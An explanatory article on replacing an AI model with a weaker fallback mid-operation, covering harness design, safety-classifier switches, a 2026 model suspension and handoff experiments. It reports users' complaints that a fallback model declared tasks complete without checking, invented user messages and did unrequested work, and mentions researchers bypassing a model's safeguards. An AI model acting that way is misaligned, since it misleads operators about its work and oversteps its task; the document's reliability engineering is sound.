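# Replacing an AI model with a weaker one in the middle of a critical operation

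## What it means to replace a model in the middle of a task

An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools that let it run programs, query databases, send messages or operate equipment. In many agents, when the model stops responding, the surrounding software can send the unfinished work to another model, often an older or smaller one. Engineers call this switch a failover, a term borrowed from the practice of keeping spare servers and databases. The primary model runs the agent in normal operation, the fallback model is the less capable one that takes over, and the cut-off is the event that makes the primary model unavailable.

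In a chat, a failover may do nothing worse than give the user a weaker answer. It can do more harm when an agent is halfway through a consequential job, because the fallback model takes over the agent's unfinished changes to the world as well as the conversation.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. The harness, not the model, executes the call, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This loop can run for hundreds of calls before the model returns a final answer. The sequence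 of messages, tool calls and results is called the agent's trajectory.

Codex sends the full history with every request, so the model doesn't need to remember anything between calls. This makes failover look easy, because the harness can send its next request to a different model, which will receive almost the same text. The amount of history it can send is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) that a model can take in and produce in a single call. When a trajectory is about to outgrow the window, the harness replaces it with something shorter, usually a summary.

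An agent's state includes the changes it has made in the world as well as the text in its context. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the two because a harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, while the agent can only partly reverse its changes to the world. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a stricter test of what counts as undoing. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime, which is why deleting a public message does not undo it. Restoring an earlier state can also erase later work, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored files from saved copies and wiped out legitimate edits made after the agent's own.

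Irreversible actions are rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls made by the company's Claude models, and Claude itself classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions are usually saved, so the figure is a poor guide to agents that operate machinery. Even at that rate, an agent that makes several hundred calls would take a few irreversible actions.

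### An invented example: twenty steps out of forty

Suppose a fault has blacked out part of a regional electricity network, and an AI agent is restoring supply by following a written procedure of 40 switching steps. At each step, the agent makes a tool call to the network's control system to open or close a circuit breaker or adjust a transformer. After step 20, the agent can no longer use its model.

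Part of the district has power again. Some breakers are in temporary positions that make sense only as preparation for later steps. A repair crew is working on one of the dead lines, and energising that line could kill someone. Earlier, the primary worked out that steps 27 and 31 must be swapped, because the written order would overload a transformer that has been running hot since the fault. It recorded this only in its private reasoning. Stopping would also do harm, because homes would stay dark and a half-restored network may not hold for long.

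### The failover, from detection to return

The harness first has to detect the loss. An outage usually causes a timeout or an error code, but a block by a safety filter can be harder to detect. Anthropic runs classifiers that can block requests to its stronger models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns an ordinary successful response with a field that marks it as a refusal, so monitoring based on error rates misses it. The provider can also hide the loss. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the outcry over Anthropic's policy of limiting the effectiveness of its Fable 5 model on some requests about AI development without notifying the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch to an older model visible. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, says that falling back to weaker models lowers correctness without triggering alerts,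 which is plausible, but the paper offers no measurement of its own.

The next step is the decision to switch, and systems differ in which failures trigger it. According to Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, Hermes Agent retries after rate limits and server errors before it gives up on the primary, but switches immediately when the provider rejects its credentials, because retrying would not help. The operator can also set Hermes to wait out a short rate limit if the provider says when it will end. If the model refuses and explains why, Hermes shows the refusal to the user and does not switch. Anthropic's server-side fallback switches after a refusal by a safety classifier, but returns errors from outages and rate limits to the caller. An operator who has set up only one of these mechanisms is not covered for the failures that the other handles.

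Next, in the handoff, the harness passes the unfinished trajectory, or some version of it, to the fallback. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) compares four forms of handoff: the full trajectory, a summary written by the outgoing model, a summary written by the fallback, or no history at all, only the files as the outgoing model left them. If the outgoing model is cut off suddenly, its summary is available only if the harness had it write one beforehand. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes the handoff in general as a function that maps the retained history to the context the new model receives, while the environment stays exactly as the earlier work left it. If the function drops something, the fallback acts on a wrong picture of that environment.

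*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) distinguishes availability, meaning that some answer came back, from continuity, meaning that the answer drew on everything that went before. It describes an eleven-second provider outage during which the backup answered and every health check passed, but the user had to start again. (Pandey and Singh's company, Metriqual, sells a remedy.) A harness that keeps the history and resends it with each request, as Codex does, runs little risk of this. The risk grows when the provider keeps the history. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 introduce a beta feature that keeps conversations on the company's servers, so that each request carries only the new messages. A harness that used this feature without keeping its own copy could lose the history along with the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a sturdier arrangement,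 in which a log of every event is stored outside the harness and a restarted harness resumes from the last entry.

Long conversations can cause damage too. When Hermes has to shorten a conversation but can't reach a model to summarize it, it drops turns from the middle and continues without them. In the power example, those turns might be steps 8 to 15.

The fallback's first action may repeat something the primary has already done. If the harness kept running when the model was lost, it will normally have logged the result of the last command. If the harness went down too, the log may end with a command and no result. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that an agent restored from a saved state words its retried requests slightly differently, so outside services treat them as new and a payment can go out twice. *ACRFence* (2026) found that none of 12 major agent frameworks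 guarantees a tool call will run exactly once. Both papers concern restarts in general, and a different model is even less likely to produce an identical request. In a power network, closing a breaker that is already closed does no harm, but if an order to raise a transformer's setting by one notch is sent twice, the setting goes up by two. It is safer for the fallback to read the actual positions of the equipment before it sends any commands.

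The last stage is fail-back, the return to the primary model, which is another handoff with the same difficulties. Hermes tries the primary again at each new message from the user. An agent working alone through twenty switching steps receives no such message, so it could finish the job on the fallback. Anthropic's server-side fallback keeps a conversation on the substitute for about an hour, but only on a best-effort basis, and the company warns developers that the original model may run again at any time. When a provider recovers only intermittently, the agent can switch back and forth between models. Salesforce, whose business agents have failover built in, prevents this with a circuit breaker, software that stops sending requests to a faltering service for a while.

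### What carries over, and what may not

A well-built harness gives the fallback model the visible transcript, which contains the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results. The fallback also finds the files and the breakers in their current state. Nous Research describes the outcome as seamless, with the agent continuing from exactly where it left off. That is true of the record, but three other things may be lost.

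The clearest case is private reasoning, the chain of thought that many current models write before they answer. The provider controls who can read it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that after a refusal, none of the permitted fallback models can read the refusing model's reasoning. The system drops those passages without an error, so the weaker model answers with less information than the stronger one had. When the conversation returns to the original model, that model can read both its own reasoning and the fallback's. Codex keeps its model's reasoning in an encrypted form that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a fallback from another company could not use it. In the power example, the swap of steps 27 and 31 is lost at this point, and the fallback sees a written procedure and twenty steps completed in order.

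The replacement may also lack habits that the prompt relied on. Engineers tune a harness to the model they have. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 4.5 model wrapped up tasks too early when it neared the limit of its context window, and added resets to the harness to prevent this. The later Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, so the resets became useless. A failover can put a weaker model into a harness from which engineers have already removed the workarounds it needs. *LLM failover is not cloud failover*, a blog post by ryanmcdonaldus, contrasts this with databases. A replacement database still understands the same query language, but a replacement model may return a different format, call different tools, make up a result when a tool fails, or continue where the primary would have stopped. The post is an opinion piece without data, but the differences it lists are the right ones to measure.

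Some of what disappears was never written down, so a transcript cannot pass it on. The primary might have checked the hot transformer again before step 27 simply because it tended to check such things, without ever having stated a plan to do so.

### Why the primary goes away

Cut-offs differ in how much warning they give and in whether the content of the agent's work brings them about.

| Cause | Warning | Does the input trigger it? |
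|---|---|---|
| Outage | Usually none | No |
| Rate limit | Some, if the operator tracks the quota | Not its content, though its volume does |
| Safety filter | None | Yes |
| Withdrawal by the vendor | Often weeks or months | No |
| Withdrawal by the customer | Whatever the customer gives its own operators | No |
| Legal order | Possibly none | No |

A vendor's withdrawal of a model is the mildest of these. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which left two months to test a successor. A customer that ends a contract or bars a supplier can make the change when no critical operation is running, if the people who decide know about the operation. Legal orders can be as sudden as an outage. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that a letter arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12 and forced the company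 to disable two models for all customers.

When a safety filter triggers the switch, the timing depends on what the model is reading. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text that the user never typed can set them off. An agent working on a power network might read a log of suspicious commands and be replaced just when the operation has become unusual. The fallback model then has to start with the difficult material. Switching back may not help, since the same text is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. Anthropic lets users of its apps choose a pause instead of an automatic switch.

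Rate limits cause a weaker version of the same problem. An agent calls its model more often during a crisis, so it is more likely to reach its limit then. If many agents switch to the same fallback model at once, they can exhaust that model's quota too.

### Standby and voting

In all these arrangements, one system acts while another waits on standby. Safety engineers also use voting, in which several systems, typically three, work on the same input at once and a comparator passes on the answer that most of them share. If one drops out, no handoff is necessary because the others have followed the operation from the beginning. The others can also outvote a system that is running normally but giving a wrong answer. A standby offers no such protection, since failover begins only when the primary stops responding.

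Voting takes more computing than a standby because every system runs all the time, and somebody has to define when two answers agree. That is manageable for "close breaker 14" but hard for a page of prose. Voting fails when two systems make the same mistake and outvote the third. A standby takes over the primary's mistakes along with its work, and it will not detect them if both models have the same blind spots. It also becomes less reliable while idle because models, prompts and tool formats keep changing, and ryanmcdonaldus expects a backup route that nobody uses routinely to be broken when it is needed.

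### Three questions at step 20

The operator of the power network can let the fallback finish the task, allow it only certain actions, or stop the task. The best choice depends first on whether the fallback does the remaining twenty steps as well as it would have if it had also done the first twenty itself, or better, or worse.

It also depends on what the written procedure left out. A specification gap is a requirement of the operation that is missing from all the text given to the fallback, such as the changed order of steps 27 and 31. The primary may have filled such gaps so reliably that nobody knew about them.

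How much a fallback model helps also depends on whether it fails together with the primary. Both may go wrong on the same input, which is called coincident failure, or a single event may disable or mislead both, which is called a common cause. The operator can see a common cause such as an outage that takes down all of one vendor's models. If both models misread the procedure in the same way, the error is harder to find, because the fallback's agreement with the primary's work would look like confirmation.

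## Models cut off or replaced in service: the record of 2026

In June 2026 a US government order cut off all users of two AI models in a single evening. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Far more often, a safety filter blocks one request and the provider hands the work to a weaker model. Anthropic, which makes the two models, has published detailed instructions for this routine replacement. The most precise timing of the June cutoff comes from a customer.

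### The evening of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

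The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. An operator with a job running that evening would have cared more about how long the model would stay available than about who was right.

Anthropic gave the time of the letter in its statement. IsDown, a monitoring service, copied the status notices from Anthropic and from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute and logged the replies until they stopped.

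| Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | The directive reaches Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts the suspension on its status page | IsDown |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | Willison |
| 9:26 pm | AWS reports that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | IsDown |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers the script for the last time | Willison |
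| 9:59 pm | The next request fails | Willison |

If Willison's access was typical, an operator who watched the status page had 69 minutes to finish a running job or bring it to a safe state, one in which it could be left alone without harm. That is enough time for many jobs, but the notice gave no deadline. It contained only a link and a statement that Anthropic had suspended access, although requests were still going through. Some operators will have concluded that the model was already gone, while others will have seen it still answering and assumed they had nothing to do.

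Willison's last request returned a 404 error, the code web services use for things that do not exist, and a sentence advising the user to switch to Opus 4.8. Failover software that changes models only after timeouts, rate limits and server errors would have treated the 404 as a mistake in its own request and stopped. Ordinary code would also have missed the substitute's name, because it was in a sentence meant for human readers.

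Anthropic's server-side fallback would probably not have helped when Fable 5 disappeared, because it reacts only to refusals by a safety classifier. An operator who had named Opus 4.8 as the fallback on every request could still have received only an error. Claude Code has a separate setting for models that are overloaded or unavailable, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code*.

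### Running sessions and new ones

Anthropic's notice did not distinguish between sessions already under way and new ones. The distinction would have mattered little for most agents, because their harnesses resend the whole history with every request and the provider's servers treat each request as new. An agent that had completed step 20 would have lost access to the model at step 21, at the same moment as a new user asking a first question.

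Ordinary outages can affect running sessions and new ones differently. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History*, a second monitoring service's copy of Anthropic's status reports, covers a failure on September 29 that began at 14:00 UTC. By 14:36 existing conversations were mostly working again, but until 14:59 many users could not sign in, open new chats or start Claude Code sessions. Anthropic asked anyone still signed in not to sign out. An agent in the middle of a job was therefore better off than one about to begin, provided its harness did not react to the first errors by closing the session and opening another. Anthropic also warned that the service might have lost some of the messages users sent during that hour. If an agent's only history is the provider's copy, any lost messages will be missing from its trajectory.

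On August 28, a fault at a cloud provider also disconnected some running sessions of Claude Code and of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, in the middle of tasks. Anthropic told users that they could retry. Retrying is reasonable for a document, but risky for an agent whose last command may already have gone through, because the command could run twice.

Pingoru's copy also records a clear case of several models failing from a common cause. On September 22 error rates rose on Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 together. Opus 5, one of the models that Anthropic substitutes for Fable, recovered last, so an operator who kept it as a backup would have seen errors on the backup for some time after Fable was back to normal. In October a billing fault caused Anthropic to wrongly pause some organisations for having reached their spending limits and to refuse their requests. A second model on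 the same account does not protect an operator against that kind of fault.

### Nineteen days on the substitute

On June 12, AWS told customers they could keep using Opus 4.8 "in full confidence". IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) recorded a 12-minute problem with the model that evening. According to IsDown's incident list, it began at 10:03 pm Eastern time, four minutes after Willison's script lost access to Fable 5.

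The timing of Opus 4.8's problems on June 12 may be a coincidence, because the model had similar episodes with and without the extra load from displaced users. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a 43-minute episode on June 6, before Fable 5 was on sale, and its *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a 42-minute one on June 17. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes errors across several Claude models on June 23. If displaced users did cause the June 12 problems, that would be a real example of the earlier warning that many agents can exhaust the same fallback at once. Whatever the cause, the fallback was unreliable at times during the suspension.

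There is less evidence about the quality of Opus 4.8's work. A post on the Japanese developer site Zenn, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* (roughly, "Testing whether Claude Opus 4.8 was nerfed"), collects user complaints from the days after the cut-off. People reported that the model did work nobody had asked for, declared tasks complete without checking them, invented messages from the user and produced broken tool calls. Such faults would matter in a half-finished operation. However, the post offers no direct evidence that Anthropic had altered the model, and users who had just spent three days with a stronger one would notice failings in Opus 4.8 that they had put up with before. Anthropic had said at the launch of Fable 5 that its lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, so the contrast would have been sharpest in long agent runs.

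There is no comparison group to help separate these explanations. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone, so nobody kept using it for the same kinds of work over the same days. There is also no public count of the operations that the cut-off damaged. IsDown classes the suspension as a minor incident, while Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* lists it as the longest of the year, at 19 days. Neither label covers what happened to the jobs running on the service.

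Customers could not plan for Fable 5's return. Vercel, which sells access to many companies' models through one gateway, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would come back. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review how deeply they had built such models into their tools and what they needed for business continuity. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. When an operator could switch back therefore depended on where it bought the model.

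Fable 5 returned unchanged, but with a new classifier in front of it. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends these to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. An agent that completed a job on Fable 5 without interruption in early June might have been switched to Opus 4.8 halfway through the same job in July. Operators would have been wise to treat the return to Fable 5 as a new deployment and test it again, even though the model's name had not changed.

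### How Anthropic replaces a model in mid-conversation

When a classifier blocks a request, whether because of the user's words or a file the agent read, the result depends on the product. Anthropic's apps switch to another model automatically unless the user turns this off, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Developers who call the models directly receive a refusal unless they have configured the switch. In Managed Agents, a service where Anthropic also runs the harness, the refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. On that service, the agent restoring the power network would stop after step 20 and wait.

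Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain to developers how Anthropic's servers switch models. If the classifier blocks the request before the primary model produces any output, the server sends the same request to the fallback model, which answers from the beginning. If the block comes partway through an answer, the server keeps the text written so far, adds a marker and has the fallback continue from there. Opus 4.8 does not normally accept a half-written answer to complete, but Anthropic makes an exception for this case.

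The second arrangement saves time, but the fallback must continue from an opening it did not write. Suppose the classifier stopped Fable 5 just after it wrote "two of the remaining steps must change places because". Opus 4.8 would have to supply the reason. The true reason, the hot transformer, was in Fable 5's private reasoning, which Opus 4.8 cannot read. Opus 4.8 might work it out from the equipment readings, or it might give a reason that is merely plausible.

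Bricken and colleagues tell developers to remove any tool call that the block cut off before they continue an interrupted answer, because it is not valid code. Developers also have to remove the first model's reasoning, which would make the next call fail. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a variant in which the developer leaves the reasoning from earlier turns in place and the server handles it. When the fallback continues a partial answer, the developer also leaves out any tool call that has no result (Anthropic gives sample code for this). Removing these calls is sound for the power network, because half a command should never reach a circuit breaker, but the fallback also loses the clearest sign of what the primary was about to do.

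After the switch, later turns go straight to the fallback. This spares the operator repeated refusals but makes the replacement harder to see. Bricken and colleagues point out that these later turns contain no marker, since no switch takes place within them. A streamed answer also has no marker if the block came before the first word. The usage record at the end of each response is the reliable check, because it lists every model that ran. A harness that logs the model it requested instead of the one that answered will attribute the fallback's work to the primary, and anyone who later investigates an accident would start from a false log.

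Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that all fallbacks are transparent, meaning that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model. This is true for a person looking at the app. When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to see the notice, and the agent's harness will not detect the change unless someone has programmed it to read the usage record.

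In large jobs, a lead agent often hands parts of the work to sub-agents. Only the agent that meets the refusal changes model, and the others stay on Fable 5. The lead may then keep delegating as though all its sub-agents were equally capable. Operators can also lose fallback coverage without noticing, because the setting applies to a single request, not to the account or session. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code that resumes work after a tool call often builds its own requests and can leave the setting out. If it does, the agent would have a fallback for its first message but not for the forty steps that follow.

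The topic of the blocked text decides which model takes over. In June everything went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's current help pages list more combinations:

| Model in use | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology | Building advanced language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no substitute |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no substitute |
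| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Blocked, no substitute |

An operator who relies on Fable therefore has two fallbacks to test. If the power-network agent came across traces of an intruder, it would be switched to Opus 4.8, the weaker of the two. Either fallback may also block the request with its own filters, be overloaded, or be out of quota. The harness then receives a refusal and has to handle it.

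The last column of the table matters if a harness has the primary write down its private reasoning as it goes, so that a handoff doesn't destroy it. Anthropic lists a running log of the model's reasoning among the things that can trigger the block for which there is no substitute model, and the request for such a log may sit unnoticed in a system prompt or a tool description. Anthropic does allow short explanations and summaries of actions, such as a note that steps 27 and 31 must change places because the transformer is hot, which would be enough for the fallback.

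The built-in switch also gives the operator little control over how the fallback model starts work. A developer can change the limit on the length of its answer or its reasoning settings, but the options that Bricken and colleagues list do not include new instructions or a shorter list of tools, so the fallback can use every tool the primary could. An operator who wants it to read the breaker positions first, or to leave the breakers alone, has to build the switch in the harness. Anthropic refunds the small extra cost of moving a conversation to another model only if the instructions, messages and tools exactly match those in the blocked request, so an operator who warns the new model about its situation loses the refund.

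Switching back to the primary model can also fail. On Anthropic's newest models, the servers check that earlier reasoning comes back with the same prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and Anthropic says they return an error if anything differs. A harness that tidied up the early history while the fallback was in charge could therefore get an error when it sends the conversation back to the primary. Developers can opt in to more lenient treatment, but only beforehand.

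### Weakening a model without telling the user

Anthropic released Fable 5 with one safeguard that it did not intend users to see. The safeguard applied to requests about developing advanced language models, such as designing training systems or specialised chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes its description in the system card, the 319-page document on the safety of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the card, Anthropic would make Fable 5 itself less effective rather than switch to another model, for instance by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it computed an answer, or applying a small additional piece of training.

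An operator has almost no defence against this. A failover leaves traces, at least in the usage record, but here the same model would have given worse answers under the same name. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations had each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their traffic would have been affected. Companies that build language models are likely to be heavy users, so the true share was probably lower, but it was still not negligible.

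Researchers and developers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found that the critics included open-source researchers as well as safety specialists who usually side with the company. Anthropic backed down the day after the release. It promised to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8 and to give developers a reason for each refusal through the API.

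Anthropic called its original choice of an invisible safeguard the wrong tradeoff, but it also explained the choice. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and have very few false alarms, according to the statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false positives, which would mean more harmless requests going to a weaker model. For a critical operation, a visible safeguard is still better, because a harness can respond to a switch it can detect by pausing, calling a person or taking tools away. It can't do this when quality declines without notice.

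Other companies between the provider and the user can also hide a substitution. The programming tool Cursor switches to its default model whenever the selected one is unavailable, and users cannot fully disable it, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Fable 5 selection switches to Composer and re-enables Composer model*. The writer calls this "the usual silent fallback". Anthropic's notices are of little use to customers whose software does not pass them on.

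Visible filters also change, which makes a switch more or less likely. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. The July 1 classifier made blocks more frequent in programming. In biology, Fable 5's safeguards at first blocked almost all questions, including harmless ones about laboratory results and symptoms. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. According to Anthropic's help page, the company updated the classifier in its own apps and on its developer platform on August 6, with other companies' clouds to follow. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

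A hospital's agent that lost Fable 5 several times a day in July might have kept it through most of August. The 85% reduction is in the number of switches and doesn't measure the outcomes of those that remained. A per-session average is also of little use to the operator of a long-running agent, because the agent reads far more text than a short chat involves, and each new file could trigger a block.

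### OpenAI's extra checks

OpenAI delays responses from its GPT-5.6 models for safety checks rather than automatically switching to another model. According to its help pages, when its systems detect a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, they run an additional check while the user waits. The answer continues if it passes; otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. Codex users may also get the option to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI says the choice is the user's and that Codex will not silently switch models through this control.

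This keeps the work with the primary model and lets a person decide whether to use the fallback, which suits a programmer at a desk. An unattended agent gets a slow response and no explanation it can use. If the check outlasts the harness's timeout, the harness will treat the model as down and may fail over to whatever model the operator has configured. OpenAI's check would then have caused a replacement that OpenAI leaves to the user to decide.

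The checks can also affect work unrelated to the requests that triggered them. After a high volume of risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from the account to its two stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. An agent restoring a power network could slow down because the security department had been testing software for weaknesses under the same account. Operators who use OpenAI's models therefore have a reason to give a critical agent its own account. A block by Anthropic's filters generally affects only one conversation, or even one sub-agent.

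### When the customer makes the break

In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to provide a version of its model without guardrails against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the designation meant that the Pentagon and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products.

Here the customer made the decision, which gave it options that nobody had on the evening of June 12. It can list the systems that depend on the model before it acts. It can also let running jobs finish on the old model and start new ones on the successor, so that no job switches models partway through. The department's partners were in a weaker position because someone else had decided for them. A contractor in the middle of a long job would have needed to know how much time it had, as Anthropic's customers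 did in June.

A customer who plans the replacement can also test it properly while both models are still available, by giving them the same jobs and comparing the results. Some jobs can start from the beginning and others from a point where the old model has done half the work.

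## Experiments in which one model finishes another's work

Researchers measure how much a handoff hurts performance by letting one model start a task, having a second take over partway through, and comparing the result with what each model achieves alone. Most of these experiments date from 2026, and several were meant to help companies save money by having an expensive model do the hard part of a job and a cheap one finish it. A failover similarly leaves the second model with a half-finished trajectory that it did not write, but nobody chooses when the switch happens.

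### The switch effect and the operator's loss

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, ran the simplest version of this experiment. One model handled every turn of a conversation except the last, and another model wrote the last. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, using 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score measures how much the wording of its last answer overlaps with the correct one. In Multi-IF, the user adds instructions over three turns, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and a conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all of them.

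The result for each pair is the switch effect. If s(A→B) stands for the average score when model A starts and model B finishes, then

switch effect = s(A→B) − s(B→B)

A positive number means that B did better at the end of A's conversations than at the end of its own. The switch effect was statistically significant at the 95% level for 16 of the 72 pairs on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about 4 on each. The effects on Multi-IF ranged from −8 to +13 percentage points, which is a lot for a single turn.

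An operator who has lost the primary needs a different number, namely how much worse the result is than if the primary had finished the job:

operator's loss = s(A→A) − s(A→B)

On CoQA, GPT-5.2 scores 0.750 alone and the much smaller GPT-5-nano scores 0.689. When nano finishes GPT-5.2's conversations, it scores 0.700, which is 0.011 above nano alone (the switch effect) and 0.050 below GPT-5.2 alone (the operator's loss). These two figures always add up to the gap between the models working alone, which is 0.061 here. Reporting only the switch effect can make a failover look harmless, because a fallback can benefit from the primary's work while the operator still loses most of the difference between the two models.

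A conversation's Multi-IF score depends partly on how well the first model followed the instructions in its own turns. When nano wrote the last turn of conversations begun by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, 46.5% of them succeeded, compared with 33.3% when nano wrote every turn. Part of that improvement is Sonnet's work. So although Sonnet also scored 46.5% when it wrote every turn, the equal scores don't show that the operator loses nothing by switching to nano.

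The second model usually gains from a stronger predecessor. Only two of the 18 significant effects on Multi-IF were negative, and in both the first model was the weaker of the pair. On CoQA, however, DeepSeek-v3.2 lost 2.5 points when it took over from Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet scores slightly higher when each works alone. Khraishi and colleagues think that the second model sometimes treats the earlier answers as settled and stays consistent with them instead of rechecking the passage, which it can still read. The equivalent in the power network would be a fallback model that relies on the transcript for a breaker's state when it could have checked the breaker.

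They also fitted a formula that predicts each switch effect by adding one number for the first model to one for the second. It accounts for 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The correlation between the two benchmarks was about 0.6 for the first model's number but only about 0.2 for the second model's. A fallback that continues other models' work well on one kind of task may therefore do so badly on another, so an operator has to test it on the job it would take over.

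### A stronger model first, a weaker one second

In a real failover, the fallback model may have to write dozens of turns and take actions in each. Ganz and colleagues tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent edits the project's files, and tests then check whether it has fixed the problem. They paired Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna. They switched models at one of seven points, the latest being the median length of the first model's runs. They tested both directions and the four forms of handoff, for a total of 58,000 runs.

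The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the stronger model started, averaged over the seven switch points.

| | Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model does everything | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Takes over with the files only | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Takes over with its own summary of the history | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Takes over with the stronger model's summary | 66.8 | 79.8 |
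| Takes over with the full history | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Stronger model does everything | 75.8 | 85.8 |

With the full history, the switch effect was +11.0 points for Haiku and +17.4 for Luna, and the operator's loss was 10.2 points with Haiku and 4.8 with Luna. Luna kept most of the advantage that Sol had given it, and Haiku kept about half of its own. The loss for the Claude pair was larger on long tasks, which matters for critical work. It was 7.6 points on tasks that would take a human less than 15 minutes and 22.9 on those that would take more than an hour. Each comparison included only about 27 of the long tasks, so the second figure is rough, but a weaker model plausibly falls furthest behind where the remaining work is hardest.

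A strong start may help a weaker model because it provides good work to build on, or because it leaves almost nothing to do. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) supports the first explanation. It found that a model can often continue a half-finished chain of reasoning begun by a model of equal or greater ability in the same family. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) cut such chains off at various points and found that the inherited text sometimes helps the second model to reason and sometimes simply contains the answer, while in other cases the second model could have solved the problem anyway. A good score after a late switch is therefore weak evidence that the fallback model can handle anything new.

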